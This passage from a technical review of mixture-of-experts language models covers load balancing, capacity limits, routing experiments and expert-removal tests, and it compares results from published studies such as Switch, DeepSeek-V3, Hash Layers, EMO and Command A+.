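The strength of the penalty hardly affected perplexity, which stayed at 35.7 when both weights were raised from 0.01 to 1.0. Later researchers found that balancing could make predictions worse, and the training text may partly explain the difference. Shazeer and colleagues used shuffled sentences from the news, so every batch contained a mixture of subjects, and the experts could specialize even when they were used equally over a batch.

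### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

The Switch models ran on TPUs, chips that require the size of every calculation to be set in advance. Fedus and colleagues therefore capped the number of tokens per expert at an equal share of the batch times the capacity factor. With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 250 tokens. If the router sends 70 percent of the batch, or 560 tokens, to the first expert, 310 of them exceed its limit. The other three experts get 80 tokens each and have room for 510 more between them, but the layer doesn't send the excess tokens there. It drops them, so no expert processes them and they continue to the next layer through the running sum.

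A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but reserves more slots, some of which may stay empty. Switch-Base processed 860 training examples per second at a factor of 2.0, 910 at 1.25 and 1,000 at 1.0. Its perplexity was almost the same at the two higher settings and slightly worse at 1.0. With a balancing loss, the models typically dropped less than 1 percent of tokens.

Another approach gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. Shazeer and colleagues did this in some of their translation models because their computers ran faster with equal loads. Each expert received a fixed number of tokens from the batch, those for which its gate values were highest. A later method called expert choice works similarly.

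Quotas are a problem for language models that predict the next token, because whether an expert takes a token depends on the tokens after it. During training, the routing can therefore leak information about the text the model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* that a model with nine expert layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token could leak more than 50 bits per token. Fifteen bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

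### The Switch loss

A capacity limit protects the hardware, but it doesn't teach the router to spread tokens. For this, Fedus and colleagues used a single loss, which GShard had also used, in place of the two from 2017:

balancing loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, and fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i. Pᵢ is the router share, the average probability that the router gives expert i before it picks the winner. The constant α sets the strength. For the uneven batch above, the sum could look like this:

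| Expert | Token share | Router share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.43, so the loss is 4 × 0.43 × α, or 1.72α. In a perfectly balanced batch, all the shares are 0.25 and the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 × α, or α.

The token shares change in jumps, so training treats them as fixed and adjusts only the router shares. Moving one percentage point of router share from A to B lowers the loss by 0.024α, because A's token share is much larger than B's. If all the token shares were equal, the same move would not change the loss. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective.

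The value of this loss can be a poor indicator of balance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) observes that if the router shares are all equal, the loss is the same for any token shares. A router that gave expert A a tiny advantage on every token could send A the whole batch and still have a loss close to α. Moving router share away from A would still lower the loss, so the loss does push towards balance in this case, contrary to the review's conclusion.

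### Adjusting the scores without a loss

A balancing loss changes the router's weights for reasons unrelated to predicting text. If the loss's coefficient α is too small, routing may collapse onto a few experts. If α is too large, predictions get worse. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes this to a conflict between balancing and specialization. Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, tried to avoid these problems by balancing the experts without a balancing loss.

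"Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts" gives each expert a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k. After every batch, the method lowers the bias of each expert that received more than the average number of tokens and raises the biases of the others, all by a fixed step, usually 0.001. The bias affects only which experts run, because the gate values still come from the original scores.

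DeepSeek's version first converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. In the invented layer from the opening section, this gives 0.88 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.73 for C and 0.27 for D, so A and C would run. If A receives too many tokens for 300 batches in a row, its bias falls to −0.3 and its adjusted score to 0.58, so B runs instead of A. DeepSeek-V3 would then divide the original scores of B and C by their sum, which gives gate values of 0.46 and 0.54.

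Wang and colleagues compared this method with a balancing loss (α = 0.001). They trained the smaller model on 100 billion tokens and the larger on 200 billion.

| Total parameters | Method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Balancing loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Balancing loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

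The bias method gave far better balance and slightly better predictions. With a step size of 0.0001, the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and with 0.01 they fluctuated later. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect balance. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports in its title a difficulty with Muon, a newer optimizer, in a model that uses the same bias rule.

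DeepSeek-V3 applied the method to 256 routed experts per layer, eight of which run for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the biases moved in steps of 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and stayed fixed for the last 500 billion. The load was even enough that the model never dropped a token. DeepSeek-V3 also kept a very weak balancing loss, with α = 0.0001, though people sometimes describe it as having none. This loss was meant to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence, the stretch of text that the model processes as one unit.

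In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the balancing loss with biases raised scores on most tests. For example, the score rose from 70.7 to 74.5 on school mathematics and from 40.2 to 46.3 on programming, but it fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on general knowledge.

These comparisons changed both the balancing method and the amount of text it covered. The balancing loss worked on single sequences, whereas the biases responded to the load over a whole training batch. DeepSeek therefore also tried a balancing loss computed over the whole batch. In models with a billion parameters, the prediction loss was 2.258 with the sequence-level balancing loss and 2.253 with either the biases or the batch-level balancing loss. With three billion parameters, the figures were 2.085 and 2.080. The biases' advantage seems to have come from balancing over more text, and removing the balancing loss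 brought no measurable further improvement.

### When balance works against a division by task

The Switch loss shows why the amount of text in a batch matters. Suppose a layer has four experts, one each for code, law, fiction and mathematics, and the router gives one expert a probability of 1 for each token. If a batch contains only code, all of it should go to the code expert. That expert's token share and router share are then both 1, so the balancing loss is 4α, the highest possible value for this kind of routing. Training then pushes the router to spread code over all four experts. If the batch contains equal amounts of all four subjects, sending each subject to its own expert gives a loss of only α, and the loss doesn't push the router to change this division.

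Large training runs usually resemble the first case, even though their data is varied. Each GPU processes a part of the full batch, called a micro-batch, which often holds only a few sequences. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often fill a micro-batch with text from one domain, and that several widely used training programs compute the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. Four GPUs with one subject each would all compute a loss of 4α, although the load over the full batch is perfectly even.

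Balancing over the full batch removes this conflict for equally common subjects, but not for others. If code makes up 40 percent of the text and the other three subjects 20 percent each, assigning one expert to each subject gives a loss of 1.12α. To bring the loss down to α, the router has to send some of the code to the other experts. In a layer with 256 experts, a subject that makes up a tenth of the text needs about 26 experts for an even load. A subject that makes up a thousandth can't fill one, so it has to share an expert with other material, which may be unrelated. Balancing is also part of the argument for the superposed specialization hypothesis, which holds that each expert covers many unrelated categories.

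*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfect balance and strong specialization can coexist. The proof constructs equal-sized groups of tokens, one for each expert, but these groups need not correspond to subjects that people would name.

The bias method doesn't avoid this pressure either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it made overall use of the experts more equal than the balancing loss did. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says the method gives experts "maximum freedom to specialize", but it allows an uneven load within a sequence or a subject only if the load evens out over the batch.

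### A controlled test of the balancing batch

Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, changed how much text the balancing loss covers and kept the rest of the training the same. They had the GPUs combine their token shares before computing the loss. Each GPU needs to send only one number per expert and can still use its own router shares. In the example with four subjects, every GPU would then use token shares of 0.25 for all four experts, and its loss would fall from 4α to α. When there were too few GPUs to process the full batch at once, they processed it in several rounds and kept a running count of the tokens each expert had received.

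The smallest model had 64 routed experts per layer and the larger two had 160. All three ran four routed and four shared experts per token, and none dropped tokens. In the table, the balancing batch is the number of 4,096-token sequences that the method counts together. The last two columns give scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Method | Balancing batch | Perplexity | Knowledge | Mathematics |
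|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 32 | 8.062 | 42.1 | 15.0 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Bias | 4 | 8.521 | 41.3 | 12.4 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Bias | 512 | 8.080 | 42.7 | 14.2 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | Loss | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
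| 15 billion | 400 billion | Loss | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 128, with running count | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Balancing the load over a larger batch lowered perplexity by 1 to 3 percent with the balancing loss and by about 5 percent with biases. This is less than the 10 percent gained by preventing collapse in 2017, but it adds very little overhead. In the smallest model, increasing the batch from two sequences to eight helped more than running six experts per token instead of four, which takes 50 percent more expert computation. Most of the gain came before the batch reached 128 sequences.

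A larger batch has more varied text, but it also gives a more precise estimate of each expert's load, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed the token shares from a random sample of tokens from the full batch, the same size as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as the 8.038 from the full batch and clearly better than the 8.167 from ordinary micro-batches, so the improvement came from the more varied text.

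Weakening the penalty on each micro-batch did little to solve the problem. Reducing it to an eighth of its usual strength lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. A weaker penalty still encourages balance within each micro-batch, which is the wrong kind, and it does less to prevent collapse.

The timing of the change mattered. In another series, the smallest model reached a perplexity of 7.383 when training used a balancing batch of two sequences throughout, and 7.199 with 512. Switching from two to 512 a tenth of the way through training gave 7.283, and switching halfway gave 7.322. Qiu and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that routing settles early in training. Switching from 512 to two at the halfway point gave 7.373, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

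Experts also specialised more by type of text with full-batch balancing. With micro-batch balancing, experts were chosen about equally often on English literature, and none had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics. With full-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently chosen experts, and these hardly overlapped with those for code. Fewer experts stood out on general English text. The router also gave higher scores to the experts it chose, which suggests that its routing was more confident.

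This is good evidence that the balancing batch affects specialization by subject. It is weaker evidence that the experts divide the task in a legible way, because an expert that runs often on mathematics may also run on much else. Labeling it "mathematics" would imply that a large share of its tokens are mathematical, which its frequency in mathematical text doesn't show. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on selection frequencies and did no more rigorous validation. They didn't remove experts or compare the specialties across repeated runs.

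Balancing over more text makes the load on individual chips less even. In the 43-billion model, a training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding a micro-batch loss at 1 percent of the strength of the main one reduced the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. DeepSeek's report describes a similar problem after training, when users may send text with a different mixture of subjects from the training data. DeepSeek handles this by keeping extra copies of experts.

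### Later models and a test with known languages

Other developers soon balanced over larger batches. *Seeing but Not Thinking* lists Qwen3 as using the full-batch loss and Kimi-VL as using biases. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) adopts the full-batch loss and cites Qiu and colleagues. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that restricts which experts each document can use. Micro-batch balancing made its training unstable because it required even use of the experts on text that was meant for only a few of them. Balancing over many documents kept training stable.

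The term "global" balancing can be misleading. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) distinguishes five scopes for the loss, three of which people often call "global". A running count, for example, only approximates a loss computed over the full batch. The paper treats the scope as part of the training objective, so two models trained with the same formula and the same α may have had different objectives.

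Specialization is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody knows the ideal way to divide the text among experts. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a case where the subjects were known. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which mostly use different scripts. Each model had a single expert layer with 32 experts, four of which ran per token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

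The researchers, who work at Amazon, first built a reference router that forced tokens to the experts for their language. When it did this for every token, the model predicted worse than models that learned their routing. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all the languages, and splitting them up by language seems to have been harmful. When the router forced only the half of the tokens that were easiest to assign to a language and let the model learn the rest, it beat every learned router they tried. Here, a division that people can name was also good for prediction, as long as it covered only part of the text. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the languages were equally common, easy to tell apart and matched to the number of experts.

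Falke and colleagues then trained 98 models with learned routing. They measured specialization by what they call routing purity, the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts. They also measured how evenly the experts were used. The balance covered from one to 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens each.

When load was balanced within a single sequence, specialization fell almost linearly as balance increased. Balancing across more sequences allowed models to have more of both, and those that did also predicted better. The balancing method mattered much less than the number of sequences. The team tested the balancing loss, biases, an auction that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, and a method that repeatedly rescales the scores until the loads are nearly equal. All four worked well when load was balanced across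 enough sequences.

Capacity limits took away this advantage. When experts dropped tokens above a limit on each device, specialization fell, and the lowest loss came from strong balancing over small batches. An expert for Thai can't take all the tokens in a Thai sequence if its capacity assumes an equal share for every expert. To avoid dropping tokens, the router has to spread them across experts, even if the balancing loss would allow specialization.

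When the researchers trained the same 98 configurations on an ordinary mixture of text, the loss on new text did not track the trade-off between balance and specialization that they had measured on the eight languages. Small trials on standard data can therefore miss the effect.

To check this at a larger scale, the team trained three models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of the ordinary mixture, balancing the load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All three used their experts about equally evenly, but the models balanced over more sequences had lower loss. The gains were largest on specialized text, such as scientific papers and mathematics, and smaller on general web pages. Falke and colleagues attribute the gains to better specialization. That fits the pattern, but they could not measure routing purity in these larger models because the ordinary text had no known division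 to compare the routing with.

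## Experiments that change the routing or remove experts

Nearly all the balancing experiments compared one trained router with another, so they can't show how much a model gains from learning to route. Several teams have tested this by fixing the routing before training starts or by choosing experts at random.

### Routing by a lookup table

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a lookup table that permanently assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. The expert still processes the token's full vector, including the context added by attention. To fill the table, the team went through the vocabulary from the most frequent token down and gave each token, regardless of its meaning, to the expert with the least traffic so far. With 8,008 tokens and 64 experts, each expert got about 125 tokens on average. DeepSeek-V4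 uses the same kind of rule in its first three expert layers.

Researchers at Facebook trained the models on Reddit discussions. Each mixture in the table below does about as much computation per token as the smaller dense model.

| Model | Experts | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | none | 222 million | 24.90 |
| Deeper dense model, more computation | none | 755 million | 22.72 |
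| Switch | 64 in one layer | 751 million | 23.65 |
| Lookup table | 64 in one layer | 751 million | 23.16 |
| Switch | 128 in one layer | 1.28 billion | 23.52 |
| Lookup table | 128 in one layer | 1.28 billion | 22.89 |
| Switch | 16 in each of five layers | 852 million | 23.00 |
| Lookup table | 16 in each of five layers | 852 million | 23.21 |

The lookup table did better than the learned router when one layer held many experts, and slightly worse when five layers held 16 each. At 4.5 billion parameters, it also did better throughout training than BASE, a learned method that gives every expert an equal load. Roller and colleagues suggest that a fixed table lets experts specialize from the first step, while a learned router keeps changing which tokens each expert handles. The table did worse than Switch on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 words, with a perplexity of 32.32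 compared with 31.76 for Switch.

The team then tried other fixed rules, again with 64 experts in one layer.

| What determines the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current token, assigned at random | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Current token, similar tokens spread across experts | 23.17 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

Sending similar tokens to the same expert gives the division that a person would find easiest to describe, but the model predicted worse than with a random assignment. Roller and colleagues think the finest distinctions are between similar tokens, which therefore benefit from separate experts. Routing by position did no better than the dense model, which had less than a third of the parameters. Extra parameters therefore helped only when the routing rule depended on something relevant to the next word, and the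 identity of the current word was enough.

A table that ignores subjects can reach as low a perplexity as a learned router, so a low perplexity is not evidence that a router has learned to route by subject. The comparison is limited because both learned methods date from 2021, before researchers began balancing over larger batches. Roller and colleagues themselves concluded that perhaps none of the routing methods of the time worked particularly well.

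### Random experts in translation

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2021) used no fixed assignment in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts*. They first trained small models with two experts per layer to translate German and Vietnamese into English. Versions of Switch that routed by token, by sentence or at random performed about equally well, and none beat a dense transformer of the same size. In one older type of mixture, nearly all inputs went to a single expert after 200 training steps. In another, the router ended up favoring neither expert. These routers had learned almost nothing useful, although there was little to learn with only two experts.

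The team then designed THOR, a model that always chooses experts at random. For each training batch, it draws two sets of experts with one expert per layer in each, makes a prediction with each set, and adds a penalty when the predictions disagree. Averaged over translation from English to Vietnamese, German and French and back, THOR scored 36.1 BLEU, compared with 33.6 for Switch, which trains its router, and 33.5 for a dense transformer. Part of the gain probably comes from the agreement penalty, because a dense model with a different penalty for inconsistent predictions reached 34.5. Still, THOR translated better than Switch even though it trains its experts to be interchangeable, which is the opposite of what the 1991 mixtures aimed for.

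### When a trained router helps

Other experiments show a clearer benefit from learning. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert had one hidden unit, and most versions ran 12 experts per token.

| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard trained router | 32.76 |
| Trained router with 80 percent fewer weights | 33.93 |
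| Dense model with the same active computation | 34.49 |
| Router frozen at random weights | 35.03 |
| Fixed hash rule | 36.04 |

In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiments, both fixed rules did worse than the dense model, so the additional parameters improved performance only when the router was trained. They emphasize instead how little performance drops without learned routing, and conclude that the experts learn useful representations anyway. Their hash rule used the token's position, which Roller and colleagues had already found useless. Each fixed model was trained only once, but the gap to the better-performing trained routers is several times larger than the usual variation between runs.

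Ternovtsii and Bilak also ran a version of the recurrence test, comparing the experts from two training runs that started from different random weights. For every expert, they listed the 20 words that its output favoured most, then looked for the most similar list in the other run. The best matches shared about five words on average. Ternovtsii and Bilak call this 500 times the chance level, but their chance level seems to describe one random pair of lists, not the best of 1,024. The best random match would share about one word, so the agreement is roughly five times as high as chance would produce. Some of the experts' roles therefore recurred, although most of the words on each list did not.

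*Self-Routing* (2026) removes the router's weights and reads the experts' scores directly from the token's vector. Its language models were about as good as those with a standard router, while those with random routing were substantially worse. Learning may still be necessary for good routing, because the rest of the model can learn to produce vectors that lead to it.

Trained routers also sometimes miss sets of experts that would perform better. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that four open models chose with other sets of the same size, without changing any weights. For tokens that a model predicted confidently, the router preferred sets that gave low loss. For uncertain tokens in difficult reasoning, its preferences did not indicate which sets would give low loss, although better sets than the chosen ones existed. Yoon and colleagues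 attribute this to the training objective, which measures the loss only for the experts that ran. In two of the models, retraining only the last layer's router changed the results on mathematics competitions.

### A proof that a router can find clusters

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* that, under strong assumptions about the data, routers can find a real division when the data contains one. The success of lookup tables doesn't contradict this result.

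In their setting, an example consists of several patches, like pieces of an image, and has a label of +1 or −1. It belongs to one of K equally common clusters. Each cluster k has a feature vector vₖ and a marker vector cₖ, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. An example from cluster k contains the marker cₖ, the feature vₖ multiplied by the label, and the feature of some other cluster multiplied by a random sign. The remaining patches are noise. To find the label, a network has to use the sign of the feature from the example's own cluster, and only the marker identifies that cluster.

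A single expert in this setting gives each patch a score f, adds the scores and predicts the sign of the total. Four examples show why this can't work when the misleading feature is as strong as the real one. The examples leave out noise patches and differences in strength.

| Cluster | Patches | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁, −v₂, c₁ | +1 |
| 2 | v₁, −v₂, c₂ | −1 |
| 1 | −v₁, v₂, c₁ | −1 |
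| 2 | −v₁, v₂, c₂ | +1 |

The first two examples differ only in the marker, and so do the last two. To get the first two right, the network must score c₁ higher than c₂, but the last two require the opposite, so it gets at least one of the four wrong. For any two clusters there are eight equally likely combinations of cluster, label and misleading sign, so the error rate is at least one in eight. This is the bound in the paper's first theorem, and it holds however many hidden units the expert has.

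The second theorem concerns a mixture that sends each example to one expert. The experts are small non-linear networks, and they must somewhat outnumber the clusters. With enough training data, gradient descent almost certainly brings the test error close to zero. The experts form K groups, each accurate on its own cluster, and the router sends nearly every example to a member of the right group.

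The proof divides training into two stages. At first the router's weights are zero, and added noise spreads the examples almost evenly among the experts. Each expert's random starting weights align best with one cluster's feature, and the experts' activation function, which cubes its input, enlarges that small advantage. The experts therefore become different before the router can distinguish them. In the second stage, the router learns to recognize the markers and sends each cluster to the experts that already handle it well. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) analyzes a similar sequence but restarts the experts once the router has learned.

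Chen and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with four clusters, using eight experts. The mixture classified 99.5 percent of test examples correctly, compared with 79.5 percent for a single network with as many filters. In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts each handled one cluster and the other four were idle, much like the spare experts in 1991. On photographs, a mixture of large image networks was no better than a single one at naming the object (95.3 against 95.5 percent). It was better at detecting whether someone had rotated the photograph (92.6 against 88.2 percent), a task they expected to contain clusters.

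The theorem shows that top-1 routing and gradient descent can produce a clean division without any labels for the clusters, but not that text has such clusters. It assumes that every example contains an unambiguous marker and that experts outnumber clusters, whereas a language model has far fewer experts than text has fine-grained categories. The proof covers image-style networks, and Chen and colleagues leave transformers and language to future work. Even where the theorem applies, the clusters may not be ones that people would name.

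### Experts assigned to subjects

Designers can also divide the work among experts themselves to make the division easier to understand. *DEMix Layers* (2021) uses labels for the source of each training text to give each subject its own experts. Users can add an expert for a new subject, remove one to restrict an unwanted subject, or mix several for unfamiliar text. However, the method requires the source of each text, and the paper tested only a few large subjects, while real subjects contain many smaller ones of very different sizes.

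*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) copies a trained language model several times and trains each copy separately on its own subject, so the copies don't need to communicate. It then merges them into one mixture of experts and trains the result further. This last stage lets the parts work together, but it may loosen the link between an expert and its subject. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies a similar idea after general training is complete. It independently trains experts for abilities such as mathematics and coding, and a developer can later replace one without retraining the others.

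These divisions pass the recognition test because people chose the subjects, but they can reduce quality. *EMO* argues that predefined subjects restrict what the model can learn and limit its overall performance. It counts *FlexOlmo* (2025) and Branch-Train-MiX among the methods that route by such subjects. The language experiment by Falke and colleagues partly supports this argument, since predictions got worse when every token had to go to its language's experts, but not when only half did.

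EMO aims to form separable groups of experts without naming the subjects. It assumes that a document usually has one subject. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and picks a pool of experts with the highest averages. It then selects eight experts for each token, using only this pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model doesn't depend on one size. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active, and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert.

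The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary mixture with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. They describe the two as equally good when all experts are available, but EMO's separable groups of experts came with slightly lower scores in four of five test categories. For example, EMO scored 57.9 against 59.7 on a set of tasks that require written answers, and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with 42.8 against 42.4.

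The benefit appears when only some experts are kept. For each broad subject in MMLU, the team ranked the experts by their average routing probability on a few examples, kept the highest-ranked ones, and discarded the rest. The table also includes a model given ordinary training followed by a short final phase with the document rule.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU score | Document rule only at the end |
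|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, EMO lost just over one point, while the ordinary mixture lost about 10. With 16, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary mixture about 15. A better method for selecting experts didn't prevent the ordinary model's losses, which suggests that its knowledge of a subject is spread over many experts. EMO's small subsets did poorly on a miscellaneous category with no common subject, as expected if each subset covers only part of the model's knowledge.

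EMO's results show that a model can keep only a small group of experts for a subject and perform nearly as well on it. They don't show that the discarded experts contain no knowledge of that subject, or that removing the group instead would preserve performance on other subjects. EMO's developers propose switching off groups as a future use but report no test of it.

### Why removal tests can mislead

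If removing a group of experts hurt the model's performance on only one subject, that would show the group is necessary for that subject and little else. In practice, the result also depends on how much spare capacity the model has and how the experimenter measures the damage.

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly whenever its experts' total support for the right answer is at least 1, and four experts each contribute 0.5, for a total of 2. Removing any one expert leaves 1.5, so the answer stays correct, and someone who tested the experts one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But removing three leaves 0.5, and the model gets the question wrong.

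The same four experts might also contribute 0.1 each to law questions, where the total support is 3. Removing all four would lower the total to 2.6 and cause no errors, so the damage would appear confined to chemistry. The model would still become less confident in its law answers, which would show up in a score based on probabilities but not in a count of correct answers.

Difficult tasks can also make experts look specialized when they aren't. If the support for a hard mathematics problem is only 1.1, removing almost any expert could make the model fail on it while still answering easy questions. Experimenters can check for this by removing the same number of experts at random. They can also check whether removing a second group of experts hurts performance on a second subject but not the first, since a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

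### Pruning experts by subject

In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), Dai and colleagues tested whether their use of small experts and shared experts had reduced duplication. They disabled increasing shares of the experts that the router ranked highest and measured the loss on general text, then compared the results with those of a GShard version that had larger experts and the same initial loss. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more, so its remaining experts were less able to replace the missing ones. This is evidence of less duplication, but a loss averaged over all text can't show whether the experts handled different subjects.

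*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) measured how much removing experts hurt performance in different subjects. For each subject, the researchers found the 128 experts with the highest gate values, then removed those that were not in the top 128 for any other subject. They tested the model on competition mathematics, advanced science questions and programming.

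| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Those only on the mathematics list | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Those only on the science list | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Those only on the programming list | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing one subject's experts lowered the score on that subject by 7.6 to 11.8 points and on the others by at most 2.3. This would be expected if the experts were divided by subject. Differences in difficulty can't explain it, because each test's score fell most after a different removal. But the rule for choosing which experts to remove made a clean result more likely, because it kept every expert that two subjects shared. The scores also count correct answers, so they could miss small losses on other subjects.

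Different subjects may share most of a model's experts. *PreMoE* (2025) ranked the experts in DeepSeek-R1 separately for several subjects and measured how much the rankings overlapped. Subjects had 80 to 86 percent of their top 128 experts in common, 28 to 42 percent of their top 16, and 4 to 16 percent of their top two. With 256 experts per layer, random rankings would share 50, 6 and 1 percent. Subjects have some experts of their own at the top of the ranking, but they overlap more than chance at every level. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) removed half of the experts in a Phi model according to their importance for different subjects. The losses were uneven and particularly large for law.

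Removing fewer experts tends to produce weaker effects. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed a single expert that the router had chosen for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and compared this with removing a matched expert unrelated to the concept. It found no reliable difference over 64 prompts per concept. The model may have compensated for the missing expert. For clock times, the model also gave the answer a probability of 99.98 percent, which left little room to see a drop.

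Even single facts rarely depend on a few experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) asked models the same question in several languages and compared the correct and wrong answers to locate the experts that held the knowledge. In GLM-4.5-Air, removing those experts left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions (18 percent) in any language. Removing experts located for a different question did only slightly more harm than removing random ones, so the method had found something specific to each question. It worked less well on questions the model could answer in more than 80 percent of the languages, perhaps because the model stores those facts more redundantly.

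### Six predictions about one large model

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of these tests on Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and runs 8 of 128 routed experts per token. They used only the routing to pick 16 experts each for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general knowledge. They recorded these six sets as predictions before removing any experts.

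They then barred the router from choosing a family and measured how much the loss rose on each kind of text. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions. Removing it had to raise the loss on its own subject more than expected from about ten random removals of the same size, and raise the loss on any other subject by no more than a third as much. They compared languages only with other languages, and abilities only with other abilities.

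| Family | Rise on own subject | Level to beat, from random removals | Largest rise elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable | not applicable |

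A rise of 1.80 multiplies perplexity by about six, which took perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met both conditions, Spanish by only 0.002. When Salomone and colleagues also required the result to hold across the statistical uncertainty in both measurements, only Arabic still qualified. Five of the six families mattered for their own subjects, but four of them also affected other subjects too much, or too uncertainly, to count as modules.

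The conclusions changed with the measure, as the chemistry and law example suggests. Removing the code family didn't change how many of 60 programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and by 11 on a general reasoning test, so by that measure the effect was far from selective. However, the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four problems.

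Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages separate more easily than abilities because a router can recognize a distinct script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code draw on shared reasoning. But Chinese also has its own script, and its family clearly failed. The researchers acknowledge they can't explain why Arabic is special.

The method may also have made modules harder to find. The paper identifies the two experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic families only as numbers 30 and 86, and the team removed each family in every layer. This suggests that a family is a list of 16 numbers applied throughout the model. Experts are numbered arbitrarily in each layer, so such a family could include many that have little to do with its subject. The team checked its method on a Qwen3 model known for separate language and task experts, but it reports a result for overlap in routing, not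 for damage from removal.

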